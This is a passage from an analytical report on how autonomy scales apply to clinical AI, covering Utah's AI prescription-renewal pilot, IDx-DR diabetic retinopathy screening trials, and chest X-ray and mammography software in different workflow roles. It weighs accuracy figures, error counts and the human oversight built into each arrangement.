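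The software may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a clinician has already prescribed the drug, but it may not start a drug or change a dose. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) puts the number of eligible drugs at about 190. These are common maintenance drugs, and they exclude controlled substances, injectables, short-course antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. When a patient asks for a renewal, the software verifies the prescription, asks about side effects and allergies, checks for interactions with other drugs and assesses whether the treatment still works. It then recommends renewal or passes the case to a physician.

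The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes three phases of the state's AI prescription renewal pilot. In Phase 1, a physician approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. In Phase 2, a clinician reviews each renewal soon after the software issues it, and in Phase 3, clinicians check a random sample. Accounts of Phase 2 differ. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes real-time review for the first 250 patients and retrospective review for the next 1,000, while Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic will sample 10% of cases.

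Utah has since tightened the requirement for leaving Phase 1. The pilot could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but each group of medications now needs its own 250, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The office must still approve the move. After seven months, the pilot remained in Phase 1. Its term ends in October 2026 unless the office extends it.

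The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected in April that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and 11 of its 14 members signed a letter calling for the pilot to be suspended. The board argued that a renewal requires clinical judgement because someone has to reassess the dose, the side effects and whether the drug still works. The state refused, saying that a physician was reviewing every decision. Physician review addresses the objection to Phase 1 but not to the later phases, which are the reason for running the pilot.

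The results from the first five months are encouraging but weak evidence. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It referred the other 28% to a physician, who judged 69% of these referrals appropriate and the rest overcautious. Across all requests, physicians agreed with the software in about 85%, wanted more information before renewing in about 6%, and thought the software too cautious in about 9%.

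Fierce Healthcare also reports a higher figure, with either a first or a second physician finding 97% of recommended renewals appropriate. The second physician reviewed only the cases that the first had not approved, so the extra review could only raise the figure. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has begun an independent review. The physicians also judged each case from the information the software had gathered, so they could easily miss what it had failed to ask. The state acknowledges in its memorandum that pharmacy records lack recent laboratory values and hospital notes, which matter most in the chronic conditions the pilot covers.

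Three of the scales describe Phase 1 quite differently, though nobody disputes what the software does. Shujaat wrote his levels for dentistry, but his definitions can be applied fairly easily outside it.

| Scale | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Festor | Level 1 or 2 | Level 3 |
| Ye | Level 3, the highest | No clear place |
| Shujaat | Level 2 | Level 4 |

In Phase 1, the software prepares a renewal and queues it for a physician's signature, which is almost exactly Ye's example of Level 3. Shujaat's checklist gives Level 2 because a clinician must approve every action. Festor's table suggests Level 1 because the software only makes recommendations, but the text on Level 2 also fits, since a physician reviews all of the output. Ye's levels measure how much of the work the software prepares, while Shujaat's depend mainly on who carries out the work and Festor's mainly on whether anyone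 monitors the software.

In Phase 2, the patient may receive the drug before a physician reviews the case. This is Festor Level 3, in which the software requests help when its confidence is low. Ye's scale has no level for this arrangement unless a review after the event counts as supervision. Shujaat Level 4 is the nearest fit because his Level 3 requires a clinician to start the task, and in Utah the patient starts it. A rater could defend Level 3 by treating the original prescription as the start, or argue for Level 5 by focusing on the later review.

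SAE's rule that a supervised prototype keeps its intended level would give a different answer. If Doctronic designed its software to work as in Phase 3, the physicians in Phase 1 are equivalent to test drivers, and the level has been the same since the first day. The Utah Department of Commerce's announcement, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, contains language that fits both views. The term "autonomous AI" fits the intended product, while a senator's principle of "doctor, not device" fits the first phase.

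Festor's responsibility column fits Utah worst. It would assign responsibility to the AI in Phase 2, but under the state's rules every renewal still carries the name of a licensed physician, who approves it directly or through a protocol set for the software. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* recommends reporting clinical autonomy on four dimensions instead of one: what a robot can sense, plan or carry out, what the AI can recommend, how far the work proceeds without human input, and who approves, overrides and remains accountable. The first dimension doesn't apply to Doctronic's software, which has no robot. Moving to Phase 2 would let the work proceed further before a human sees it and would remove the prior approval, but the software's recommendations and the physician's name on the prescription could stay the same.

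## Diabetic retinopathy screening without a clinician reading the images

In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result that no clinician has to confirm. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI the FDA authorised in any field of medicine. In Utah's pilot, by contrast, a physician still approves every prescription renewal. IDx-DR's maker, IDx of Coralville, Iowa, is now called Digital Diagnostics and sells the program as LumineticsCore.

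Diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes, is the main cause of blindness among working-age Americans. Treatment works best early, when patients often have no symptoms, so people with diabetes need regular eye examinations. Fewer than half keep to the recommended schedule (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018, *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*). IDx-DR moves the examination to the primary care clinic, where these patients already go.

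### One patient's visit

Suppose a 58-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes who has never been diagnosed with retinopathy comes in for a check-up. A staff member uses a Topcon NW400 camera to take two colour photographs of each eye, one centred on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and one on the macula, the area of sharpest vision. The operator needs no background in eye care. In the trial that led to authorisation, the operators had never photographed an eye before and received four hours of training.

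The photographs go to the company's server, where one algorithm checks that they show the right area and are sharp and well exposed. If they fail, the operator finds out within seconds and tries again. After three failed attempts, the trial's protocol called for eye drops to widen the pupils and up to three more attempts. About 65% of participants needed only one attempt, and 24% needed the drops.

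A second algorithm then uses a separate detector for each kind of sign of disease, such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits, and combines their outputs into one result for the patient. The threshold is "more than mild" retinopathy, which means level 35 or higher on a standard severity scale, or swelling of the macula, in at least one eye.

The American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018) gives the wording of the two diagnostic results. The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR* (2018), states what the clinic should do with each output.

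| Output | What the clinic should do |
|---|---|
| More than mild retinopathy detected: "refer to an eye care professional" | Refer the patient immediately |
| Negative: "rescreen in 12 months" | Strongly encourage the patient to return for another test |
| Insufficient quality | Retest immediately or refer; if the pupils are already dilated, an eye-care provider should see the patient |

The physician reviews the result and advises the patient, but is poorly equipped to question it. Abràmoff and his co-authors note that primary care providers may not feel comfortable evaluating a retina.

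### How far the driving terms fit

The intended use, the manufacturer's statement to the regulator of what the device is for, works much like an operational design domain. It covers adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and it names a single camera model. The software can reject a blurred photograph, but the clinic must check that the patient's age and medical history fit.

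The output "Insufficient quality, refer" resembles a minimal risk condition, because the software withholds a diagnosis instead of guessing and does so without anyone watching for the failure. According to the FDA summary, this output may itself be a warning sign, since a cataract or sight-threatening retinopathy may have spoiled the photographs. But unlike a car that has stopped on the hard shoulder, a patient without a result is no safer until somebody examines her eyes.

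The larger difference is that an SAE Level 4 vehicle completes the journey within its domain, whereas IDx-DR makes a diagnosis alone but provides no treatment. After a successful test, someone still has to arrange the appointment, the patient has to attend, and an eye specialist has to decide on treatment. This also makes the program hard to place on the medical scales. It fits Bitterman Level 4, because no clinician stands by to make the diagnosis. But it only returns information, which puts it closer to Shujaat Level 2. That level also requires the physician to approve or reject the recommendation, which few primary care physicians could do from the photographs.

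### The pivotal trial

Abràmoff and his co-authors enrolled 900 people at ten American primary care sites in 2017. After the clinic's own operator had finished taking images, a certified photographer took another set with a different camera. This set included stereo photographs, which covered more than twice as much of the retina as the operator's images, and optical coherence tomography (OCT), a scan that measures the retina's thickness. Three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote without knowing the software's result.

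Both the software and the reading centre produced a result for 819 participants. The software detected 173 of the 198 participants with more than mild retinopathy and cleared 556 of the 621 without it. After statistical adjustment, Abràmoff and colleagues reported a sensitivity (the share of diseased patients detected) of 87.2% and a specificity (the share of the others cleared) of 90.7%. The software could produce a diagnosis for 96.1% of participants with a reference grading, a measure called imageability.

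Both estimates exceeded their targets of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. The formal test was easier to pass, since the study only had to rule out sensitivity below 75% and specificity below 77.5%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be somewhat below the target. IDx funded the study, but an outside contractor locked the software beforehand and denied the company access to it and to the results until the data were final.

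An almost identical version had reached 97% sensitivity in the laboratory. In that test, experts graded the same flat photographs that the software received, so disease that the photographs did not show could not count as a miss. The trial's reference standard was much stricter. Ophthalmologists who examined patients directly also missed many cases by that standard, detecting 33%, 34% and 73% in three earlier studies.

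### What happens to 1,000 patients

The results depend on how common the disease is, and it was more common in the trial than it would be in a similar clinic. Partway through, the researchers began to seek out people with poorly controlled blood sugar to find enough cases. Among the 500 analysed participants who joined without this targeting, 97 (about 19%) had more than mild retinopathy, so 20% is a fair assumption for the prevalence in such a clinic.

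At that rate, 200 of 1,000 patients have the disease and 800 do not. With an imageability of 96.1%, 39 patients get no diagnosis. If failed photographs are equally common in both groups, this leaves 192 patients with the disease and 769 without it. Multiplying 192 by the sensitivity gives 167 detected cases, and multiplying 769 by the specificity gives 697 patients correctly cleared.

| Output | More than mild retinopathy | No or mild retinopathy | Total |
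|---|---|---|---|
| Detected | 167 | 72 | 239 |
| Not detected | 25 | 697 | 722 |
| Insufficient quality | 8 | 31 | 39 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

About 30% of the positive results are false alarms, which send the patient on an unnecessary visit to a specialist, who will probably notice the mistake. But the 25 patients the software misses go home with a negative result, and no clinician looks at their photographs. At a prevalence of 12%, the software would miss only 15 patients, but 79 of its 179 positive results would be false.

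Most of the missed patients would probably have moderate disease. In the trial, the software flagged all 16 participants with proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced form. It missed one of the 38 participants whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease, and four of the 51 whose photographs or OCT scans showed it.

The FDA accepted the remaining risk partly because retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so a later screening may catch what the first one missed. The disease becomes easier to detect as it worsens, though the patient has to come back. A second test the same week would be of little use, since in a separate study of 24 participants, each tested ten times, 23 received the same diagnosis every time the software could read the images. The FDA also expected annual eye examinations to catch some of the misses, but this argument is weaker because IDx-DR exists largely for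 people who skip those examinations.

When no clinician reads the images, signs of other eye diseases can go unnoticed. The software gave a negative result to six of the 11 participants with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and to 13 of the 26 with changes that can indicate macular degeneration. It was not designed to detect either disease, and its label warns against using it to rule them out, but a specialist reading the same photographs might have followed up some of these patients.

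### Trials in young people and in a crowded clinic

Even an accurate screening test is of little use if patients never have it. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of 164 patients aged 8 to 21 at a paediatric diabetes centre. One group had the AI examination during their visit, and the other received scripted education and a referral to an eye-care provider. Within six months, 100% of the first group had completed an examination, compared with 22% of the second.

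The 100% follows almost automatically from the design, since those patients were already on site. The 22% still shows how many examinations can be missed after a referral, even though this group had received more encouragement than usual. The trial also used the software outside its domain, because the FDA had authorised it only for patients aged 22 or older. A retina specialist who reviewed the images estimated its specificity at 78.9%, well below the figure for adults. Together with an estimated sensitivity of 100%, this implies that about 15 of the 25 positive results were false.

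In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial*, Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues (2023) tested whether the software saves specialists' time. At an eye clinic in Bangladesh, eligible patients had the AI examination on all 105 days of the trial, but the clinic acted on the results on only 51 of those days, chosen at random. On those 51 days, patients with a negative result could go home without seeing a specialist. The clinic completed 1.59 visits by diabetic patients per specialist hour, compared with 1.14 on the other days, a gain of 40%.

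The specialists handled about 1.12 diabetic patients an hour on both kinds of day (their visits divided by their hours), so the whole gain came from the 331 patients whom the software sent home. The patients who reached a specialist had more complex conditions on average, which is a sensible use of scarce expertise. The clinic had only three specialists and far more patients than it could see, so other patients immediately took the free places. A clinic with fixed appointments would gain only if it scheduled more patients.

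Michael Abràmoff, an ophthalmologist affiliated with the manufacturer, is an author of all three trials.

### Rival systems and their cameras

The FDA's 2018 decision created a device class that competitors could enter through the 510(k) route. EyeArt, from the California company Eyenuk, followed in 2020. *Artificial intelligence in managing retinal disease* gives its sensitivity as 96% and specificity as 88%. AEYE-DS, from AEYE Health, obtained clearance in November 2022 for use with the same Topcon camera as IDx-DR, and later for a handheld one. Fierce Biotech's *IHealthScreen nabs FDA nod for AI-backed dx to spot mild diabetic retinopathy* describes a more recent entrant, iPredict-DR, which works with a different camera.

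AEYE-DS needs one photograph of each eye instead of two. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, report a sensitivity of 92% or 93% in each of three trials, and a specificity between 89% and 94%. They criticise IDx-DR for taking up to half an hour and for needing eye drops in about a quarter of patients. Most of them work for AEYE Health, which makes AEYE-DS. Their results do not show that AEYE-DS is more accurate than IDx-DR, because the confidence interval for its sensitivity in the main trial, 83% to 97%, overlaps heavily with that of IDx-DR, and the two systems examined different patients.

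The practical complaint is stronger. AEYE Health's *New Real-World Data Shows AEYE-DS Autonomous AI Achieving a 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes a clinic study in which one newly trained operator obtained results for 245 of 256 patients without any drops. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a similar effort by Digital Diagnostics, a 2023 trial of LumineticsGo, which takes one image of each eye with a handheld camera and captures less of the retina than the original system. The new equipment changes where and on whom the software can work, but not its level on any of the scales.

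### Use and attendance after referral

American clinics have been slow to adopt these systems, although autonomous retinal screening has had its own billing code since 2021. *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema* cites an analysis of 2019 to 2023 which found that fewer than 5% of diabetic patients had AI screening. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues put the share of IDx-DR and EyeArt at under 0.1% of all American screenings, while the maker of IDx-DR reports its use in more than 1,000 clinics, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. These figures measure different things, and two come from companies with an interest in the answer, but none is evidence that the software has become routine.

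Ordinary clinics also get fewer usable photographs than the pivotal trial did. *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026) lists a Stanford programme that used IDx-DR without eye drops, where 35% of the images were ungradable. If the same share of patients in the calculation above had ungradable images, 350 of the 1,000 would leave without a diagnosis instead of 39, and ungradable images, supposedly the exception, would be the most common reason for a referral.

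Leigh and his co-authors pooled six studies and found that patients referred after AI screening were 1.89 times as likely to attend as those in the comparison groups (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03), but they rate the certainty of this evidence as low. Some programmes added telephone calls or text reminders. Two studies compared patients who had just received a positive result with patients referred routinely without any result, and patients with a reason to worry would probably attend more often whoever had read the images. In one of these two studies, the trial in young people, 16 of the 25 patients with a positive result (64%) saw an eye-care provider.

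Attendance can be much worse. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* followed 64 referred patients. Only nine (14%) acted on the advice, and five of those went to facilities without eye care. The most common reason for not going was the harvest.

In the calculation, the software detects 167 patients with the disease. Even if 64% of them saw a specialist within six months, as in the trial in young people, about 60 would not, which is more than twice the number the software misses. Reminders and help with appointments could therefore protect more patients than raising the software's sensitivity by a few percentage points.

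### Human graders for the positive results

A screening programme can keep its human graders and have them review whatever the software flags or cannot read. In the calculation, they would examine 278 sets of photographs instead of 1,000 and could remove many of the 72 false alarms. But they would not see the 722 negative results, so they could not catch the 25 patients the software missed. This is still rule-out use, in which software clears some cases as normal without a clinician examining them.

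A recent evaluation with the English National Health Service compared eight algorithms across more than 200,000 screening encounters. One of them, from the Indian company Remidio, could reduce reliance on human graders by up to 80%, according to The New Indian Express' *Bengaluru med-tech firm’s AI system demonstrates high accuracy*, an article based largely on the company's own announcement.

Waiting for human review can also reduce attendance. In a randomised trial in Rwanda, one of the six that Leigh and colleagues pooled, software from a different developer selected 275 patients for referral. Half heard the result at once, and 51.5% of them attended. The others waited three to five days for a human grader, and 39.6% attended. The difference only just reached statistical significance, but if it applied to the 167 detected patients, about 20 more would reach a specialist. A programme has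 to weigh this against the unnecessary visits that a grader would prevent. Having a grader available while the patient waited could provide both benefits.

Graders also provide a check on the software. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* points out that removing the clinician gives up a continual source of feedback. A clinic that relies on the software alone may learn about false alarms from the specialist, but it has no comparable way to learn about missed cases. Reading a random sample of the negative results would provide one, with a fraction of the work of reading them all.

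### How much one narrow task proves

IDx-DR gives a yes-or-no result for one disease, so its success may be weak evidence about autonomy in the rest of medicine. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* points out that "autonomous" here means selecting patients for referral, without making a final diagnosis.

In *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI*, Abramoff, Tobey and Char defend the term "autonomous AI", which they define as a system that makes a clinical decision without human oversight and whose creator assumes medical liability. They add that screening is highly complex and that previously only ophthalmologists and optometrists, about 0.02% of Americans, did it, after long training.

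That is good evidence that the task is hard, but the task is still narrow. SAE Level 4 also covers narrow tasks, such as driving an airport shuttle. IDx-DR also has an unusually convenient fallback. When it cannot read a photograph, the clinic can refer the patient for an eye examination, and the disease usually allows time for the appointment. A program that doses drugs for sepsis could not postpone its decision this way.

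## Radiology software at different points in the workflow

IDx-DR always gives the result itself, without a clinician reading the photographs. A radiology department, by contrast, can use the same chest X-ray program to check a radiologist's reading, to set the order in which the radiologist opens images, or to report normal images that no radiologist opens. The software's authority depends on which use the department chooses, so it is hard to assign the software a single level.

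### The radiology scale

In *Levels of Autonomous Radiology* (2022), Ghuwalewala, Kulkarni and colleagues adapted the SAE levels to reading scans and kept the level names almost unchanged. They work at DeepTek, an Indian imaging company, and at a hospital in Pune.

| Radiology level | Software | Radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | None | Does everything by hand |
| 1, radiologist assistance | Stores images, adjusts contrast, joins scans together | Performs most tasks |
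| 2, partial | Prioritises cases and supports the diagnosis | Supervises and approves every diagnosis |
| 3, conditional | Diagnoses under the conditions it was trained for | Stands by to override it under other conditions |
| 4, high | Diagnoses under any conditions | Steps in when the software asks for help with a complex case |
| 5, full | Takes the case from first diagnosis to finished report | Has no necessary part in the case |

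Levels 2 and 3 closely follow the SAE levels with the same numbers. The radiologist supervises the software at Level 2, as a driver does the car, and resembles SAE's fallback-ready user at Level 3. Level 1 does not match SAE Level 1. Storing or brightening an image does none of the diagnostic work, so it would be Level 0 on the SAE scale.

The two scales diverge at Level 4. An SAE Level 4 vehicle performs its own fallback but works only within a limited domain. Radiology Level 4 software must work regardless of conditions but still calls on a human for hard cases. SAE removes the domain limits only at Level 5, while radiology Level 5 adds the task of writing the report.

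Ghuwalewala and colleagues also seem unconvinced by Level 5, the top of their own scale. Their account of it ends by predicting that software will prepare diagnoses and reports under supervision and human radiologists will make the final decision, which is Level 2 by their definitions.

### One classifier in four positions

Suppose a hospital buys a classifier that labels every chest X-ray "normal" or "possibly abnormal". As a second reader, it labels images that a radiologist also reads in full. As a queue sorter, it moves the possibly abnormal images to the front of the radiologist's worklist. As a rule-out reader, it reports the images it labels normal and leaves the others to the radiologist. As a sole reader, it reports every image.

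In a hypothetical example, 100 of 1,000 images are abnormal, and the classifier has a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 28%. It flags 99 of the abnormal images and misses one. It clears 252 of the 900 normal images and flags the other 648. In total, it labels 253 images normal and flags 747.

| Position | Who sees the image | Who signs the report | Who could catch a missed abnormality | Images no radiologist sees | Abnormal images among them that the software calls normal |
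|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second reader | Software and radiologist | Radiologist | Radiologist, at the same reading | 0 | 0 |
| Queue sorter | Software and radiologist | Radiologist | Radiologist, after a longer wait | 0 | 0 |
| Rule-out reader | Software; radiologist sees only flagged images | Software for cleared images, radiologist for the rest | The doctor who requested the X-ray, or a later audit | 253 | 1 |
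| Sole reader | Software | Software | The doctor who requested the X-ray, or a later audit | 1,000 | 1 |

The classifier makes the same mistake in every row. In two of the positions, a radiologist can still correct it, though one who trusts the label may miss the abnormality too. In the other two, the patient's own doctor receives a normal report and would need a reason to doubt it, such as persistent symptoms.

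The classifier's position in the workflow also determines whether it is useful. It would be unusable as a sole reader, because 648 healthy people would get an abnormal report. It would also sort a queue poorly, because it would move three-quarters of the images to the front. An abnormal image that it flags would be read about 374th on average, compared with about 500th in an unsorted queue. As a second reader, it would flag so many normal images that a radiologist might start to ignore it. It performs well only as a rule-out reader, where it removes a quarter of the work and misses one abnormality.

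A product with a different balance of errors suits a different point in the workflow. *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device* evaluated another product, which correctly labelled 62 of 64 abnormal images and 346 of 458 normal ones. At those rates, the same 1,000 images would produce about 317 flags, and a flagged abnormal image would come up about 159th in the queue on average. But in rule-out use, about three abnormal images would go unread by a radiologist instead of one. Because the evaluation included only 64 abnormal images, the true number missed could easily be higher or lower.

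### The Danish study of normal reports

The error rates in the illustration come from *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023), which tested a commercial program. AuntMinnie's *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows* identifies the program as ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit. The researchers collected chest X-rays taken of 1,529 adults at four hospitals in the Copenhagen region in January 2020. Two chest radiologists labelled each image without seeing the software's output, and a third settled disagreements.

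They found 1,100 abnormal images (72%) and 429 normal ones. The software flagged 1,090 of the abnormal images, a sensitivity of 99.1%, and cleared 120 of the normal ones, a specificity of 28.0%. It could therefore have correctly reported those 120 normal images, 7.8% of the total, by itself.

Nine of the software's ten misses were harmless findings, such as an extra rib or slight wear in the spine, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-rays* (2023). The tenth was a faint pneumonia in a 44-year-old man, which showed up on a CT scan five hours later. The hospital's own report, written by a radiologist in the usual workflow, had also called his X-ray normal.

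The original hospital reports recorded an abnormality in 72.3% of the abnormal images, and in 93.5% of those with critical findings. Comparing the software with these reports probably overstates its advantage, because a radiologist writing for a particular patient may leave out an old, harmless change that the study's readers would label as abnormal. The comparison on critical findings is fairer, and the software still did better, detecting 616 of 617.

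The saving was small mainly because 72% of the hospital images were abnormal, compared with the 10% assumed in the illustration, which left few normal ones to remove. The software could have reported 11.6% of outpatient images. Oxipit describes a study at Oulu University Hospital in Finland in which ChestLink could remove 36.4% of the normal images from primary care. A clearance is also less reliable when more of the images are abnormal. In the Danish sample, ten of the 130 cleared images (about 8%) were abnormal by the strict standard, compared with one in 253 in the illustration.

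In this retrospective study, the software analysed old images, and no patient received its report. The researchers called for larger trials in which radiologists continue to review the images that the software reports. Such trials could show how often the software is wrong, but not how doctors and patients behave when a normal report comes from software alone.

### ChestLink in Europe

ChestLink received its European CE mark in March 2022 as a Class IIb medical device. Hardian Health's *Autonomous Radiology AI*, a consultancy's analysis from around that time, reproduces ChestLink's intended use. If the software classifies an X-ray with confidence as having no "actionable" findings, it generates the report and no radiologist reads the image. Otherwise, it sends the image to a radiologist.

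ChestLink is hard to place on the radiology scale because it has features of three levels. It decides only under set conditions, which suggests Level 3, but it also refers harder cases to a human, which suggests Level 4, and writes finished reports, the task that distinguishes Level 5. Level 3 is the most sensible choice, though the product's own description explains what it does more clearly than any of the three levels.

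The regulatory class is not an autonomy level either. Under the European rules, software that informs a diagnosis is normally in Class IIa. It moves to Class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously worsen a patient's health, and to Class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Hardian Health concluded that a Class IIa triage product would have to move up to Class IIb before its maker could claim autonomous reporting. But at least three other chest X-ray products were already in Class IIb without claiming autonomous reporting.

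Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* sets out three stages for introducing autonomous reporting. The software first analyses a hospital's old images to estimate how much work it could take over. It then writes preliminary reports on new images, which hospital and company staff monitor. It issues final reports by itself only in the last stage. The company says pilot sites had used the supervised stage before the CE mark and could now move to the last one. Moving from preliminary to final reports gives the software far more authority but requires no change to the classifier.

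In *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*, the Swedish company Sectra, which bought Oxipit in April 2026, still recommends the product for sites that already run the "semi-autonomous workflow". During the same shift, the current version acts as a rule-out reader by signing off normal images, as a queue sorter by prioritising the others, and as a detection aid by marking up to 75 kinds of finding on them for the radiologist.

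Most evidence of ChestLink's performance in actual use comes from its maker, Oxipit. AuntMinnie's *Oxipit secures CE Mark for autonomous imaging AI* reports the company's claim that the software processed more than 500,000 X-rays in pilots with 99% sensitivity and no clinically relevant errors. Without a description of who checked the cleared images and how, readers can't rule out that errors went unnoticed.

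Like ChestLink, breast screening software may soon report normal examinations without direct review by a radiologist. *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026) reports that software from Vara received a CE certificate in September 2026 to do this in 32 European countries.

### MASAI and the number of readers

The strongest trial evidence concerns software that determines how many radiologists read an image, a role that none of the four positions quite covers. Swedish breast screening normally uses two radiologists. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or reading with AI support. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read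 examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (*The Lancet*, January 2026). The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, meaning cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round (or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening). These include the cancers that screening missed.

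| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in interval cancers (82 cases with AI support against 93 without), which news coverage reported as a 12% reduction, could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers set out to show that AI support was no more than 20% worse, and the upper limit of 1.18 falls just inside that margin. The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI-supported screening also detected 29% more cancers and cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

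The trial's results are good evidence for the whole arrangement, but they do not show which part helped. Marking suspicious areas on the screen may help a single radiologist find more cancers, which could have made up for the missing second reader. The results also do not support rule-out use, because a radiologist read every examination.

On the radiology scale, the MASAI software is at Level 2 because it prioritises cases and a radiologist makes the diagnosis. A program that only marked suspicious areas would be at the same level. But the MASAI software also determined that most of the women in its group would not have their images read by a second radiologist, which gave it considerable control over the safeguards around diagnosis.

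### Separate roles for software and radiologists

Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard and Eric Topol of Scripps Research argued in a 2025 editorial in the journal *Radiology* that departments should give radiologists and AI separate roles instead of having them interpret images together. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* summarises their argument that radiologists who work alongside software do not know when to trust it, so some ignore it and others rely on it too much. Several studies had failed to find the expected benefit from combining doctors and AI.

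They propose three ways to divide the work. The software can go first, for instance by preparing the patient's history before the radiologist interprets the image. The radiologist can go first, and the software then drafts the report and suggests follow-up. Or the department can allocate cases, with some going to the software alone, some to a radiologist and some to both. Their example of allocation is rule-out use, in which a program clears normal screening results and passes on only the abnormal ones.

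Rajpurkar and Topol's proposal addresses the real problem of over-reliance, since radiologists cannot over-rely on a label they never see. But when software handles a case alone, the department loses the second look as well as avoiding the confusion. Cases must also be allocated correctly at the start, because a misallocated case may never reach the person who would have recognised the mistake. Rajpurkar and Topol call for pilot programmes with openly shared results. So far, MASAI is closer to a test of the blended approach than of theirs.

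Evidence on the division of work remains scarce. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review, finds that most studies evaluate algorithms in isolation rather than with radiologists in clinical workflows. An algorithm's sensitivity is enough to estimate the misses in rule-out use, as in the illustration, but the misses in second-reader use also depend on how the radiologist responds to each flag.

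Radiologists may see the same software output before or after they interpret an image themselves. A 2026 consultation draft from the Royal College of Radiologists, *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)*, proposes having the AI analysis ready before the radiologist starts. For trainees, however, it recommends hiding the software's marks until they have formed their own view, because the marks could anchor their judgment.

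### What regulators and professional bodies accept

*Regulating the use of AI in healthcare*, published by the UK's Royal College of Radiologists in January 2026, describes autonomous AI as "not currently permissible or well-evidenced", though the College expects such tools could play a greater role in time. The College wants regulators to demand more evidence as the task becomes more autonomous or the possible effect on patients grows. Its consultation draft adds that radiologists will keep medicolegal responsibility for interpreting images whether or not they use AI. Researchers have separately used mock trials to study how juries might divide the blame.

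A commission on healthcare AI published its blueprint for British regulation on 10 September 2026. The commission found broad public support for AI in healthcare, but only with strong safety standards, human oversight and openness about when AI is in use, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation* (2026). The blueprint also recommends continuous monitoring in real use. The Australian and New Zealand college (RANZCR) had already favoured a human in the loop in its *Autonomous AI Position Paper* (2024).

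The American College of Radiology and RSNA once told the FDA that autonomous algorithms "should not be implemented at this time", as AuntMinnie's *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI* reports. The college has since turned to managing AI in practice. Its council approved a practice parameter for imaging AI at its 2026 annual meeting, and its Assess-AI registry helps practices monitor their software.

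Recent FDA decisions on chest X-rays concern software that works with a clinician. In September 2026 the agency cleared a DeepHealth product that detects and locates suspected abnormalities, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). Hall (2026), in *FDA Issues Breakthrough Device Designation for AI CXR Triage Software*, reports that the agency also gave a breakthrough designation to triage software for collapsed lungs and for air trapped in the centre of the chest. This designation is meant to speed up development and review and is not a clearance. In June, Aidoc (2026) announced the same designation for First Read, which drafts the text of chest X-ray reports for a clinician's final approval. The company says First Read has the same underlying architecture as its cleared triage software for abdominal CT. The FDA still considers the two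 uses separately.

### Whether approval fixes the level

That practice suggests an objection to treating autonomy as a property of the workflow. A manufacturer gets approval for an algorithm together with its intended use, and ChestLink's intended use specifies that no radiologist reads the images it clears. An autonomy level could therefore belong to the approved product, much as an SAE level describes the manufacturer's design and stays the same even if the driver misuses the system.

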